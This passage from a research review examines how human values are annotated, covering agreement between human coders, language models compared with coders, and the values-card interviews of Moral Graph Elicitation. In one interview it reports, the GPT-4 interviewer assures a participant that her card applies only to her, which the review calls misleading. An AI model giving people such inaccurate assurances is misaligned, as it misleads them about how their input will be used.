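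The 25 calibration answers may not fully explain the random forests' better results. The forests learned from 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuned model, and can probably predict fractions such as 1.4, while that model gives whole numbers. The study doesn't report a test of the forests without the calibration answers, which would have shown how much the answers contribute. The researchers tested the forests on new posts, but the training data included other ratings by the same people, so it is unknown how well 25 answers would work for someone new.

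Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried to predict how a person would interpret a text from other labels by the same person. Five computer science students read 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy and labelled each one for sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and values. The students agreed fairly well on topics (kappa 0.514) but barely better than chance on values (0.014). A language model with 8 billion parameters then predicted each student's value labels.

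Given only the comment, the model had an average F1 of 0.217. F1 rose to 0.351 when the prompt also included the student's four other labels for that comment and nine similar comments that the student had fully labelled. Adding only one of the four kinds of label, such as emotion, brought no overall improvement. The highest F1 for any student was 0.444. That student knew the most about value theory and may have labelled more consistently.

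The example comments in the prompt included the student's own earlier value labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels alone. When the prompt had no examples, adding all four of those labels for the comment being classified raised F1 only to about 0.24. The study is also very small, but it does suggest that how a person reads values in a text is connected to how they read other aspects of it. The method isn't a practical way to get value labels, because a student who has already made those four judgments about a comment could name its value with less effort than the method requires.

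### Error or perspective

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement like this as error. On that view, a post either expresses humility or it doesn't, each reader makes mistakes, and averaging removes most of them. The crowd labels for arguments were merged on the same assumption, using MACE, a program that estimates a single right answer.

Perspectivism holds instead that different labels can be right for different readers, so disagreement provides information about the readers. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which keeps several perspectives in the data, from a strong version, which also represents them in a model's output. The personalized ratings belong to the strong version. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because the word implies that two views can't both hold. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*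 (2025) goes furthest by arguing for preserving the variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), since it reflects the diversity of human values.

In the survey, agreement with the group's average rose as the group grew, as one would expect if individual errors were cancelling out. But participants' comments show that some of them disagreed without misreading anything. For example, when a post described a magnetic storm hitting the earth, one reader praised its author for giving others useful information, and another called the northern lights "a good reminder of the beauty of earth".

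Even this example doesn't require perspectivism, because the first reader judged the act of posting and the second judged the event in the post. They might have agreed if the instructions had said which of the two to rate. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates five sources of problems in labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Each calls for a different remedy, and researchers can't tell from a low correlation which one is needed.

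The humility ratings for the post about invisible disabilities raise a similar doubt. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid, but their survey defined humility as recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. The post's reminder not to judge strangers by their appearance is humble in a more everyday sense. A reader who gave it a 5 may have interpreted the post differently from other readers or may have forgotten the definition.

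### What repeat labelling would show

Researchers could test the two views by having people rate the same posts again after a few weeks, once they have forgotten their answers. The differences between readers are mostly momentary if a reader's second ratings are no closer to their first than to another reader's. They are stable if each reader gives nearly the same ratings both times but readers still differ from one another. Epstein and colleagues report no such test.

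It would also show how much personalization could achieve. By the same reasoning, if a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.25, even a perfect model of that person could reach only about 0.50. A perfect model of the shared view could already reach 0.45, so personalizing would gain little. If the two sets correlated at 0.64, the limit would be 0.80, and most of the possible improvement would remain to be made.

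In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) studied four tasks other than labelling values, such as recognizing offensive language. They chose texts that earlier coders had disagreed about and had sixteen people label them twice, two weeks apart. People's labels matched another person's 66.7% of the time and their own earlier label only 74.2% of the time.

Ratings of how subjective Estonian texts were turned out to be even less stable. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports first-round correlations between annotators of −0.24 to 0.15. When two of the annotators rated 250 texts again, their new ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ratings. This is hard to explain if each annotator rates from a fixed perspective.

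In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were in meaning. Their alpha was only 0.33, yet every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is a loose standard, but guesses would not have met it every time.

Stable labels don't prove that a perspective is valid, because a reader who misunderstands "humility" will misunderstand it again next month. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use agreement between readers, and each reader's agreement with their own earlier labels, to sort texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward ones. Two experts read and sorted the same texts, but they often disagreed, and their final decisions were not significantly related to the agreement figures. Asking readers to explain their ratings and checking the explanations against the definitions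 would probably better distinguish perspectives from misunderstandings.

The pattern of confusion between labels can also help distinguish difficult texts from careless labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators of political texts in Setswana confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, apparently because indirect criticism is hard to classify. In later batches they began to confuse every label with every other, which looks more like carelessness.

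*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to remove careless labels while keeping real differences between annotators. Its program assumes that each group of annotators, such as the supporters of one party, has one correct label for each item, and treats any other label from that group as a mistake. In simulations, its estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulated annotators fit the program's assumption, since they belonged to two groups whose members shared one opinion. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which models how individuals label moral content in tweets, notes that when information about annotators improves a model, the gain often comes from their personal habits rather than shared demographics. Where that is true, using one label per party would still hide much of the variation.

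### When everyone needs the same label

Personalized labels suit purposes that concern only one reader, such as giving someone a feed with more posts that they consider caring. But a feed can also be personalized using shared labels. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to give posts the same value labels for everyone, and personalized only how much each value counted in a user's feed. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the resulting feed from X's usual one, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. An advantage of shared labels is that anyone can inspect and dispute them.

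A newspaper study or a public consultation needs a single answer even when readers disagree about whether a post shows humility. Averaging gives one but can misrepresent what readers saw. If six people rate a post 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 and 0 for humility, the rounded average is 2. None of them gave that rating, and the result would be the same if all six had seen a little humility. Publishing the six ratings, or reporting that half the readers saw humility, would show the disagreement.

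A personalized model can produce such a figure for a larger population by predicting many people's ratings and counting them, but somebody has to decide which people to count. For the consultation, the choices might include all citizens, those the policy affects, or those who commented, and the totals will differ between these groups if readers project their own values. Perspectivism doesn't specify which group to use, and researchers who average over whichever coders signed up are also choosing a group, though not deliberately.

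The survey measured what people saw in posts, and each reader is the authority on what they saw. But when an agency reads a comment to find out what its author cares about, six readers who all see humility in the comment can all be wrong about the author.

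## Language models compared with human coders

People often see different values in the same post, so one person's label is an unreliable standard for judging a language model. Researchers have tested models with three designs: blind coding by people and models, verification of a model's labels, and counts of how often several models give a text the same label. The figures from these designs can't be compared directly.

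### Why verification gives higher figures

Suppose two coders working independently can't decide whether "I always help my neighbours when they ask" expresses benevolence or conformity. If each has to pick one, they will agree about half the time. If a model proposes benevolence and the coders only have to say whether that is acceptable, both will probably approve, as they would have if it had proposed conformity. Agreement could rise from about 50% to 100%, even though neither coder reads the sentence differently.

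Checking a model's labels can also overlook values that the model missed. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a language model assigned Schwartz's ten values to entries in ValuePrism, the dataset of values, rights and duties. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of these labels, 300 for each value, and marked 95% "Correct". They saw only labels the model had assigned, so a model that missed half of the values could have done just as well. Each psychologist checked a different set of labels, so it is unknown whether two of them would have rejected the same ones.

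People may also approve a label simply because it is already there. Neither this check nor the earlier one on ValuePrism included deliberately wrong labels to detect this.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because it may not involve people at all. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a paper on AI counsellors, two models scored replies for goal persistence. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.73. Three people with counselling training scored a sample of the same material and averaged only 0.13 with one another. The models applied much the same standard, but the people's scores give little support for it.

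### A thousand Russian texts

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) used blind coding on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Twelve people labelled the texts, with two working independently on each. They could consult definitions and examples, and had to choose one main value. The 20 models in the main analysis also chose a main value, plus two alternatives, but were given only the names of the values.

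The reference labels came from two other models. One was ValueLlama, which specializes in measuring values, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 62.4% | 0.582 |
| One person and the reference | 78.1% | 0.756 |
| The 20 models and the reference, on average | 68.3% | 0.65 |
| Best model (Gemma-4-26B) and the reference | 85.9% | 0.84 |

Chance agreement is easy to calculate because the ten categories are balanced. If two coders each use every value for a tenth of the texts, they will both choose a given value by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of texts, which adds up to 10% across the ten values. For the two people, kappa is therefore (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.582. The same calculation gives the two model kappas in the table.

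Agreement between two people fell below Krippendorff's lower boundary of 0.667, even though the texts were unusually clear. ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini both labelled 43,165 candidate texts and agreed on 14,516, about a third. GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that a text expressed none of the values, which it did for roughly 19% of the candidates. The two models agreed on about 41% of the rest. Chetvergov and colleagues discarded every text on which the models disagreed, then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. They limited how many could come from one source.

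The 62.4% therefore applies only to texts that were easy for two models to classify. People would probably agree less on the other two thirds. The selection also excluded a much larger share of texts for some values than for others. The models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled as power, but only 19% of those labelled as stimulation. People had to choose a value for every text, so the study tests categorization, not detection.

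Human support for the reference labels also depends heavily on whether one person or both must agree with them. At least one person chose the reference label for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61%. These shares are almost exactly what one would expect if each person departed from the reference on a random 22% of texts, since 0.78 × 0.78 is 0.61. The disagreements therefore seem to come more from individual slips and preferences than from a shared set of ambiguous texts. This is plausible because most of the ambiguous texts had probably been discarded from the collection.

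The models' average of 68.3% also does not show what language models can do. The panel included older models such as SOLAR-10.7B, and the three most accurate, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.6-27B (80.6%) and Ministral-3-14B (79.7%), are small compared with the leading commercial models.

### Confusions that run one way

In about 51% of the models' errors, the chosen value was next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. Each value has two neighbours among the nine possible wrong answers, so evenly spread errors would be neighbours 22% of the time. Adjusting for the labels each model overuses raises this only to 24%. When a model chose a neighbour by mistake, the reference value was its second or third choice 88% of the time, compared with 47% for other mistakes.

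Some of these confusions ran mostly in one direction. The table shows each confusion as a share of all the models' answers for texts with that reference label.

| Reference label | Model's label | Share | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

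The models' mistakes between stimulation and hedonism partly cancel out in a total, but their mistakes between universalism and benevolence leave universalism undercounted. Universalism was the reference label for 10% of the texts but made up less than 6% of the models' answers. A researcher relying on these models could conclude that people are talking about helping those close to them when they are asking for fair treatment for everyone.

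The names of the values may partly explain the disagreement. In everyday English, benevolence means kindness to anyone, not just to people close to oneself, so a model given only the word could reasonably apply it to a demand for equal access to care. The human coders had the definition, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models.

The models also differ widely from one another, which the average does not show. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Chetvergov and colleagues do not break down the human coders' errors in the same way, so it is unclear whether people tend to make the same mistakes. They have published the human labels, so this should be fairly easy to check.

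### Do models state values more plainly?

Two people agreed much better in a study of advice written by GPT-4o. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had them independently label 240 responses to everyday dilemmas. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the coders recorded whether the text encouraged it, discouraged it, discussed it neutrally or did not express it. Kappa for these four labels was 0.81. For whether a value was present at all, the article reports 0.75 in one place and 0.81 in another.

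One likely reason is that the prompt for the advice defined the ten values, so GPT-4o had the coders' categories when it wrote, unlike people posting on social media. The prompt also asked for decisive advice, so there were probably fewer passages where coders had to guess which side the text supported.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) provides some evidence that models state values more plainly than people do, even when the task is just to give the moral of a story. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of 588 morals written by people, but in only 2.6% of 392 written by GPT-4o and a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8% of the human-written morals and 0.1% of the model-written ones. However, it may be easier for a model to classify the kind of phrase it tends to produce, so these figures don't show that people would find the model-written morals easier to classify.

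Detection can depend heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4o found no value in about 211 of the 588 human-written morals, while Gemini found none in about 28. The two models must therefore have disagreed about whether a value was present in at least about 183 of them.

The way kappa was calculated may be another reason for the figure of 0.81. It is unclear from the article whether Rakshit and colleagues pooled all ten values into one kappa. If they did, coders would get credit for knowing that some values are common and others rare. Suppose five values each occur in 60% of texts and the other five in 5%. Two coders who assigned labels at random at these rates, without reading the texts, would agree on 71% of the decisions. Pooling puts chance agreement at 56%, so their kappa would be 0.34.

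A better test would have the same two people label human-written and model-written advice about the same dilemmas, without telling them which is which. If kappa were much lower for the human-written advice, the 0.81 would mostly reflect how GPT-4o writes.

The nearest comparison so far comes from people's own descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the values in descriptions from 1,500 people in 75 countries, using a list adapted from Schwartz's theory. One person coded all the responses and another independently coded a tenth of them, with a kappa of 0.49. The responses average only 40 words and the list of values was different, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.81 can't all be due to who wrote the text.

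On the same tenth of the responses, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report a kappa of 0.55 between human and model labels. The first coder had already seen the model's labels and reported becoming more sensitive to requests for obedience as a result. The comparison is therefore partly a verification check, and it does not establish that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other. The kappa of 0.49 is less affected by this problem because the second coder had not seen the model's labels.

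In the study of advice, the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to detect values and GPT-4.1 to decide whether the text encouraged them, and together the models agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.62. The researchers had first revised the models' definitions of the values to increase agreement with the human coders. For example, the new definition of benevolence excludes general kindness and requires concern for a specific person close to the one receiving advice. It is unclear whether they used the same 240 texts to make these revisions. If they did, kappa would probably be lower on new texts.

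### Values extracted from conversations

A model can also name values freely instead of choosing from a list. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in February 2025. They used a model to filter 700,000 conversations down to the 308,210 in which the response required significant judgement as well as facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation, using one to four words per value.

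Claude 3.5 Sonnet received different prompts for the two sides of the conversation. For the chatbot, it looked for values that the responses either stated or demonstrated, for instance by steering a request in another direction. If a user complained about a job that didn't match their role and the chatbot suggested reshaping it, the label could be "personal agency". For users, it looked only for explicitly stated values. It found 3,307 different values for the chatbot and 2,483 for users, but no user values in 55% of the conversations.

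Six people reviewed the results for a separate set of 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the values attributed to the chatbot in 79 conversations (98.8%) and those attributed to the users in 75 (93.8%). For privacy reasons, nobody read the conversations in the main sample, so it is unclear whether the 80 were typical of it.

Huang and colleagues' review was a verification check, but stricter than those in the ValuePrism studies. Reviewers had to think of the values they would have named and judge whether the model's list covered them, so they could notice omissions. But they also read the model's list and reasoning, and had to decide for themselves which values were close enough to count as a match. One reviewer who had thought of "honesty" might accept "transparency", while another might not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did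 not measure agreement between reviewers.

People could have coded blind, by writing their own lists of values before seeing the model's. Comparing the lists would have been awkward, because two coders who meant the same thing could write "honesty" and "truthfulness", but someone who did not know where any list came from could judge which entries matched. If a person's list matched the model's about as often as it matched another person's, that would be much better evidence than an approval rate of 98.8%.

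The reviewers also struggled to decide whether the values in a text were Claude's own. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, religious devotion clearly shapes the text, but it isn't clear that it is Claude's value. Huang and colleagues found this especially difficult with persuasive writing such as marketing copy. Better matching would not solve the problem, because two coders could agree completely about which values such a text contains and still disagree about whose they are.

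### Ratings for ranking a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate social media posts from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values so that they could rank feeds by value. They compared its ratings with human ratings that Epstein and colleagues had collected for about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.95 points from the human average, while a single person's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with the consensus better than an individual does.

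The comparison is blind, but a coder who answered 0 to everything might have come even closer than GPT-4o, with an error of about 0.8 points if these posts resemble the full survey. GPT-4o also had a lower squared error than individual coders (1.45 against 1.74), a measure that gives more weight to large errors, although a coder who always answers 0 would be a useful comparison there too. By rank correlation, however, a prompted GPT-4o agreed with individuals slightly less than they agreed with each other.

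People and the model also had different instructions. The survey's raters were told to count posts that opposed a value, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told GPT-4o to count only posts that supported it. A post angrily calling a tradition pointless could therefore get a 5 from a person and a 0 from the model, even if both followed their instructions correctly.

In the first of two experiments with users, the researchers also tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked using these ratings. Participants saw X's usual version of their own feed and a version ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They chose the value-ranked version 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose it every time when the value was nature, but only 47.1% of the time when it was interpersonal conformity.

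This is good evidence that GPT-4o can put relevant posts at the top of a feed, but poor evidence that its labels could be used to estimate how common caring is. Each version showed only 20 of about 270 posts, so the model could miss most posts about caring and still pass if the ones it ranked highest were about caring.

### When models match people

How well models compare with people also depends on how the people prepared. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students identical instructions for 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The students, who were also the researchers, did not train together or discuss difficult texts. On the task of recognizing moral rhetoric, the students' alpha was 0.46.

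On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61. All the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but caution that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

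In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) applied 72 codes about teaching to messages that educators had sent to an AI service. Three people discussed borderline cases in three rounds of calibration before coding separately. Overlap, the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number that either had used, averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

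Those discussions may explain some of the gap, since the models had only the coders' written definitions. Choosing from 72 codes is also much harder than answering yes or no, so the two studies differ in task difficulty as well as training.

Liu and colleagues then asked an education researcher who had not coded the messages to compare pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes in 58.8% of its comparisons with people, which is not significantly more than half, and GPT-4o's in 39.8%. This is only one expert's opinion, but it suggests that a model can agree poorly with people without coding badly.

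It also suggests that results for GPT-4o, which several of the value studies used, are a poor guide to how newer models perform. Even the newest models in these comparisons were available by July 2026, so the scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. They also don't show how well Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would recognize Schwartz's values, since neither was tested on value coding here.

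### Errors that models share

A vote among several models can't remove errors they share. In the teaching study, when all five models gave a message the same code, a human coder had also given it that code 63% of the time. Another person's codes predicted the human coder's at least as well. An overlap of 0.52 between two people means that roughly 68% of one person's codes also appear in the other's set, if the sets are the same size.

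The models were not necessarily wrong in the other 37% of cases. For a code about inquiry and deep questions, the expert endorsed 65% of the disputed labels from models and 23% of those from people. For a code about adapting tasks to students' levels, the expert endorsed 27% of those from models and 86% of those from people. A vote among models would preserve both the labels that people had missed and the ones that models tended to overuse.

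Models also seem to share habits in how they label the Russian texts. For 50 of these texts, neither person chose the reference label, but the published accuracy figures imply that the 20 models chose it about 53% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Both people may have misread some of the texts. But the reference labels also came from models, so the 20 models may have been repeating a reading that people don't share. This could help explain why Gemma-4-26B matched the reference more often than people did.

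Nakamura and colleagues measured how evenly the 13 models split on each text, from 0 when they all agreed to a maximum of 0.5. On the tasks with better human agreement, this measure averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students all agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. Researchers can therefore choose texts for human review by looking for disagreement between models. They also need to review a random sample of the rest, because the models will not disagree if they all make the same mistake.

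### The wording of the prompt

Models can label the same text under many prompts without remembering their earlier answers, which makes it easy to test how much a prompt's wording matters. For most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, small changes to the prompt altered the labels more often on texts the students had disagreed on. Clear rules about what to include mattered more than techniques such as assigning the model a role.

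The students also rewrote the instructions for one low-agreement task, recognizing discussion of an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64 when compared with the students. Some of the students' improvement may reflect familiarity, because they were recoding the same texts with rules they had written themselves. Familiarity doesn't explain the models' improvement, which is therefore better evidence that the new rules helped.

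Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, though, did worse with the new, longer instructions, perhaps because the instructions were too complex for them. In the tests on the news and manifesto corpus, adding definitions and coding advice helped all the prompted models slightly.

A different prompt can also change which values count. Huang and colleagues used a second prompt to find only values the chatbot had explicitly stated. In one of their examples, a user asks for shorter product titles and the chatbot supplies them. The original prompt produced "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", and the second produced "none". Both answers are reasonable, but a researcher who gave one prompt to a model and the other to a person would record a disagreement.

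Chetvergov and colleagues used only one prompt, with the names of the values in English and the rest in Russian. Running the same models again with the definitions given to the human coders would show how many of the universalism texts the models still label as benevolence.

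## Filtering in the values-card interviews

In Moral Graph Elicitation, the interview method that produces values cards, GPT-4 questions the person who made a statement, decides what that person values, and asks them to confirm it. Most coders can't check their labels this way because they never meet the people whose words they label. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or somebody asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

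In a second stage, participants read stories written by GPT-4 about a person who moves from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Their votes connect the cards into a "moral graph", which the researchers want to use to train AI models. Because the voting comes after the coding, any mistake in a card carries over into the graph.

### From a slogan to a card

People usually answer the opening question with goals, norms, rules or slogans rather than values, so the chatbot has to sort these answers before it can ask a useful question. If someone offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. It can also ask about a time when the person lived by the value, or about someone they admire for doing so. These questions draw out what the person, or their role model, paid attention to. The answers become a list of "attentional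 policies", the things someone attends to when making a choice.

GPT-4 then applies the instrumental test, which should leave only the items that the person considers part of living well. A separate prompt turns these into a card with a title, a short summary and the list.

| GPT-4's decision | Rule | What the participant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer a slogan or a rule? | If so, ask for the good behind it | Nothing directly, since they see only the next question |
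| What does the person attend to? | Ask about choices, personal stories and role models | The list on the card |
| Is each item more than a means? | Keep what the person considers part of living well | The items GPT-4 kept, but not the ones it dropped |
| How should the card read? | Write a title, a summary and a list | The wording, which they can ask to change |
| Does an existing card express the same value? | Apply four merging criteria | Whether the shared card represents them |

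*OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the trial by the researchers' organization, the Meaning Alignment Institute, gives two examples of finding the good behind a statement. "Talk to the local religious leader" is a rule, and the underlying value may be that the girl should have wise mentors. "Her body, her choice" may come from recognizing that people have to live with their decisions. Both interpretations are plausible, but someone who recommends the religious leader may instead believe that the church has authority over such decisions, which is closer to tradition on Schwartz's list. A second coder with the same transcript could choose that reading.

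The chatbot is supposed to do the same with statements that the institute doesn't consider values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design before the trial, suggests that "white supremacy" might become "protecting my community" and that "making the suckers pay" might become "taking agency over my situation". A coder using Schwartz's values would probably put "making the suckers pay" under dominance and its replacement under self-direction.

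The institute wants this change because it is looking for motives that other people can relate to. But GPT-4's mistakes will probably lean the same way, towards motives that sound better than the person's own. This matters for one of the trial's main findings, that Republicans and Democrats agree on values more than they seem to. If the cards omit what the two sides disagree about, both sides will agree about the cards even though they still disagree about abortion.

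### Rating ideology from 1 to 5

The researchers also wanted to know whether people who started with a slogan felt well represented at the end. They had a language model rate each participant's first answer from 1 to 5 for how ideologically motivated it was. The prompt lists three signs of an ideological answer:

- It echoes political slogans or talking points and ignores the specifics of the question.
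- It makes strong normative judgements about other people's lives.
- It aims to persuade the reader.

The prompt doesn't specify whether one sign is enough or what separates a 2 from a 4. It also differs from the paper's definition, under which an ideological statement aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. For example, a coder following the prompt could give a 4 to the answer "No decent parent lets a boy sit at a screen all day," because it judges other people's lives and tries to persuade. Under the paper's definition, the same answer would probably get a 1, because it defends no political arrangement.

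Klingefjord and colleagues grouped the ratings into three levels and found no correlation with whether participants thought their values expressed what they cared about. They had thought strongly ideological people might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them, and the result suggests that most did not. But inconsistent ratings would weaken any correlation, and 89.1% of participants felt well represented, so there was little variation to explain. If two people had rated a few dozen of the answers without seeing the model's ratings, readers would know how much to rely on the lack of correlation.

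The researchers used another prompt to identify participants who had mentioned having or considering an abortion, whom they treated as having relevant experience. The most common value in the 60 conversations it identified was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%, or about 13. The researchers cite this value's rise through the graph as a sign that expertise surfaces as more people take part. Because the value came up in so few conversations, misreading a few transcripts might have changed which value counted as the experts' choice.

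### The "Religious Adherence" interview

The researchers published one full interview, with the participant whose answer to the abortion question received the highest ideology rating. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that abortion would be murder.

When the chatbot asked one participant for a personal story, she cited the commandment against killing instead. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her, and she recalled once thinking she was pregnant. She was a Christian at the time, but would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She said her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice.

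This story is an odd basis for a card about faith, since she describes a choice that her faith did not guide. Her next answer is more useful. When the chatbot asked what she attends to in moments of reflection, she said she thinks about how others would feel and not just about herself. She also remembered being scared and failing to consider the full outcome of her actions. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

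It then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", with the summary that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The project's own test requires each item on the list to be something she attends to and considers part of living well.

| Item on the card | Basis in the interview | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where religious beliefs guide decisions | She turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do | Doubtful: it describes when the value applies, not what to look for |
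| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | None: she mentions fear, worry and confidence | Not on this evidence, though she may well have such feelings |
| Actions that align with religious beliefs | She wants to stay on the right path | Doubtful: it restates the rule without saying which actions |
| Consequences of not adhering | She regrets not considering the full outcome | Unclear: avoiding bad consequences may be only a means |

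The card leaves out how others would feel, which is the clearest thing she reports attending to. A second coder could reasonably have written a card about considering other people before oneself, which is closer to benevolence than to tradition. The chatbot also didn't ask whether following her religion matters to her for its own sake. The closest it came was asking whether the Bible gives her confidence, which treats reading it as a means. For many believers, obeying God is an end in itself, so her value might pass the instrumental test even though the card as written does not.

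*Part of Being*, a guide to writing values cards, suggests imagining a friend who has the value but hasn't noticed that they could live by it in their current situation. The card should show the friend exactly what to attend to. A friend who received a "Religious Adherence" card would learn only that they should follow their religion, which they presumably already knew.

The participant first responded to the card with "Yes exactly", then added that it should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users, but she still said no. When the chatbot asked her to think only of her own interactions with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value,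 and the published interview ends with the card unchanged.

Her condition changes what the value is. She wants people to follow what she believes is the true faith, whereas under the card, ChatGPT would support whatever faith the user has. The two lead to similar advice for the Christian girl in the question, but they conflict for a Muslim. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the cards are meant to shape a model that many people will use. The moral graph limits each value to certain contexts, such as advising someone in distress, but those contexts come from the situation, not from the beliefs of whoever supplied the card.

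Klingefjord and colleagues interpret the interview more favourably: in their view, it uncovered what the participant attends to, and the card is substantially less ideological than her first answer. It is less ideological, but partly because it leaves out a claim she made three times. They chose this interview because she gave the most ideological answer, so typical interviews may have gone better. A newer model than GPT-4 might also have put her condition on the card.

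### Merging cards

When GPT-4 has written a new card, the system looks for existing cards with similar lists, and a prompt decides whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards can become one if all four of these criteria hold:

1. Someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
2. A person who expressed one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
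3. The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
4. Those who expressed the cards would see any difference between the lists as an oversight, and agree to correct both.

The second and fourth criteria require GPT-4 to predict how people would react. The newer participant can at least correct its prediction, because they see the existing card and can say how well it represents what they care about. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier design used a looser rule, under which two values were the same if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. That rule could have merged the values of someone who tells the truth out of respect for the listener and someone who tells it to avoid getting caught.

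Merging left 85 distinct values. If the 97% of participants who reached a card had one each, there were about 485 cards, or nearly six for every value. This is a lot of merging under a rule that requires people to attend to exactly the same things, especially when the researchers divide honesty into three values. GPT-4 may have applied the rule loosely. The cards may also have resembled one another because the same model wrote them all, in which case some of the apparent agreement between participants comes from the model's style.

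The number of values can also depend on the order in which people arrive. For example, card B may be close enough to both A and C to merge with either, while A and C are too different to merge with each other. If B comes first, A and C both merge with it, leaving one value. If A comes first, B merges with A and C remains separate, leaving two.

A second coder could repeat the merging, but measuring their agreement with GPT-4 would require kappa or F1 rather than raw percent agreement. The 485 cards form about 117,000 pairs, and if the 85 groups were all the same size, only about 1% of these pairs would belong together. A coder who merged nothing would therefore agree with GPT-4 on about 99% of pairs.

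### Completion and endorsement

The trial's best-known figures measure completion and satisfaction. In the trial, 97% of participants completed the interview and reached a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Of those who saw their merged cards after the process, 95% felt well represented. Neither figure measures whether another coder would have written the same card, and the 97% includes the "Religious Adherence" participant despite her objection.

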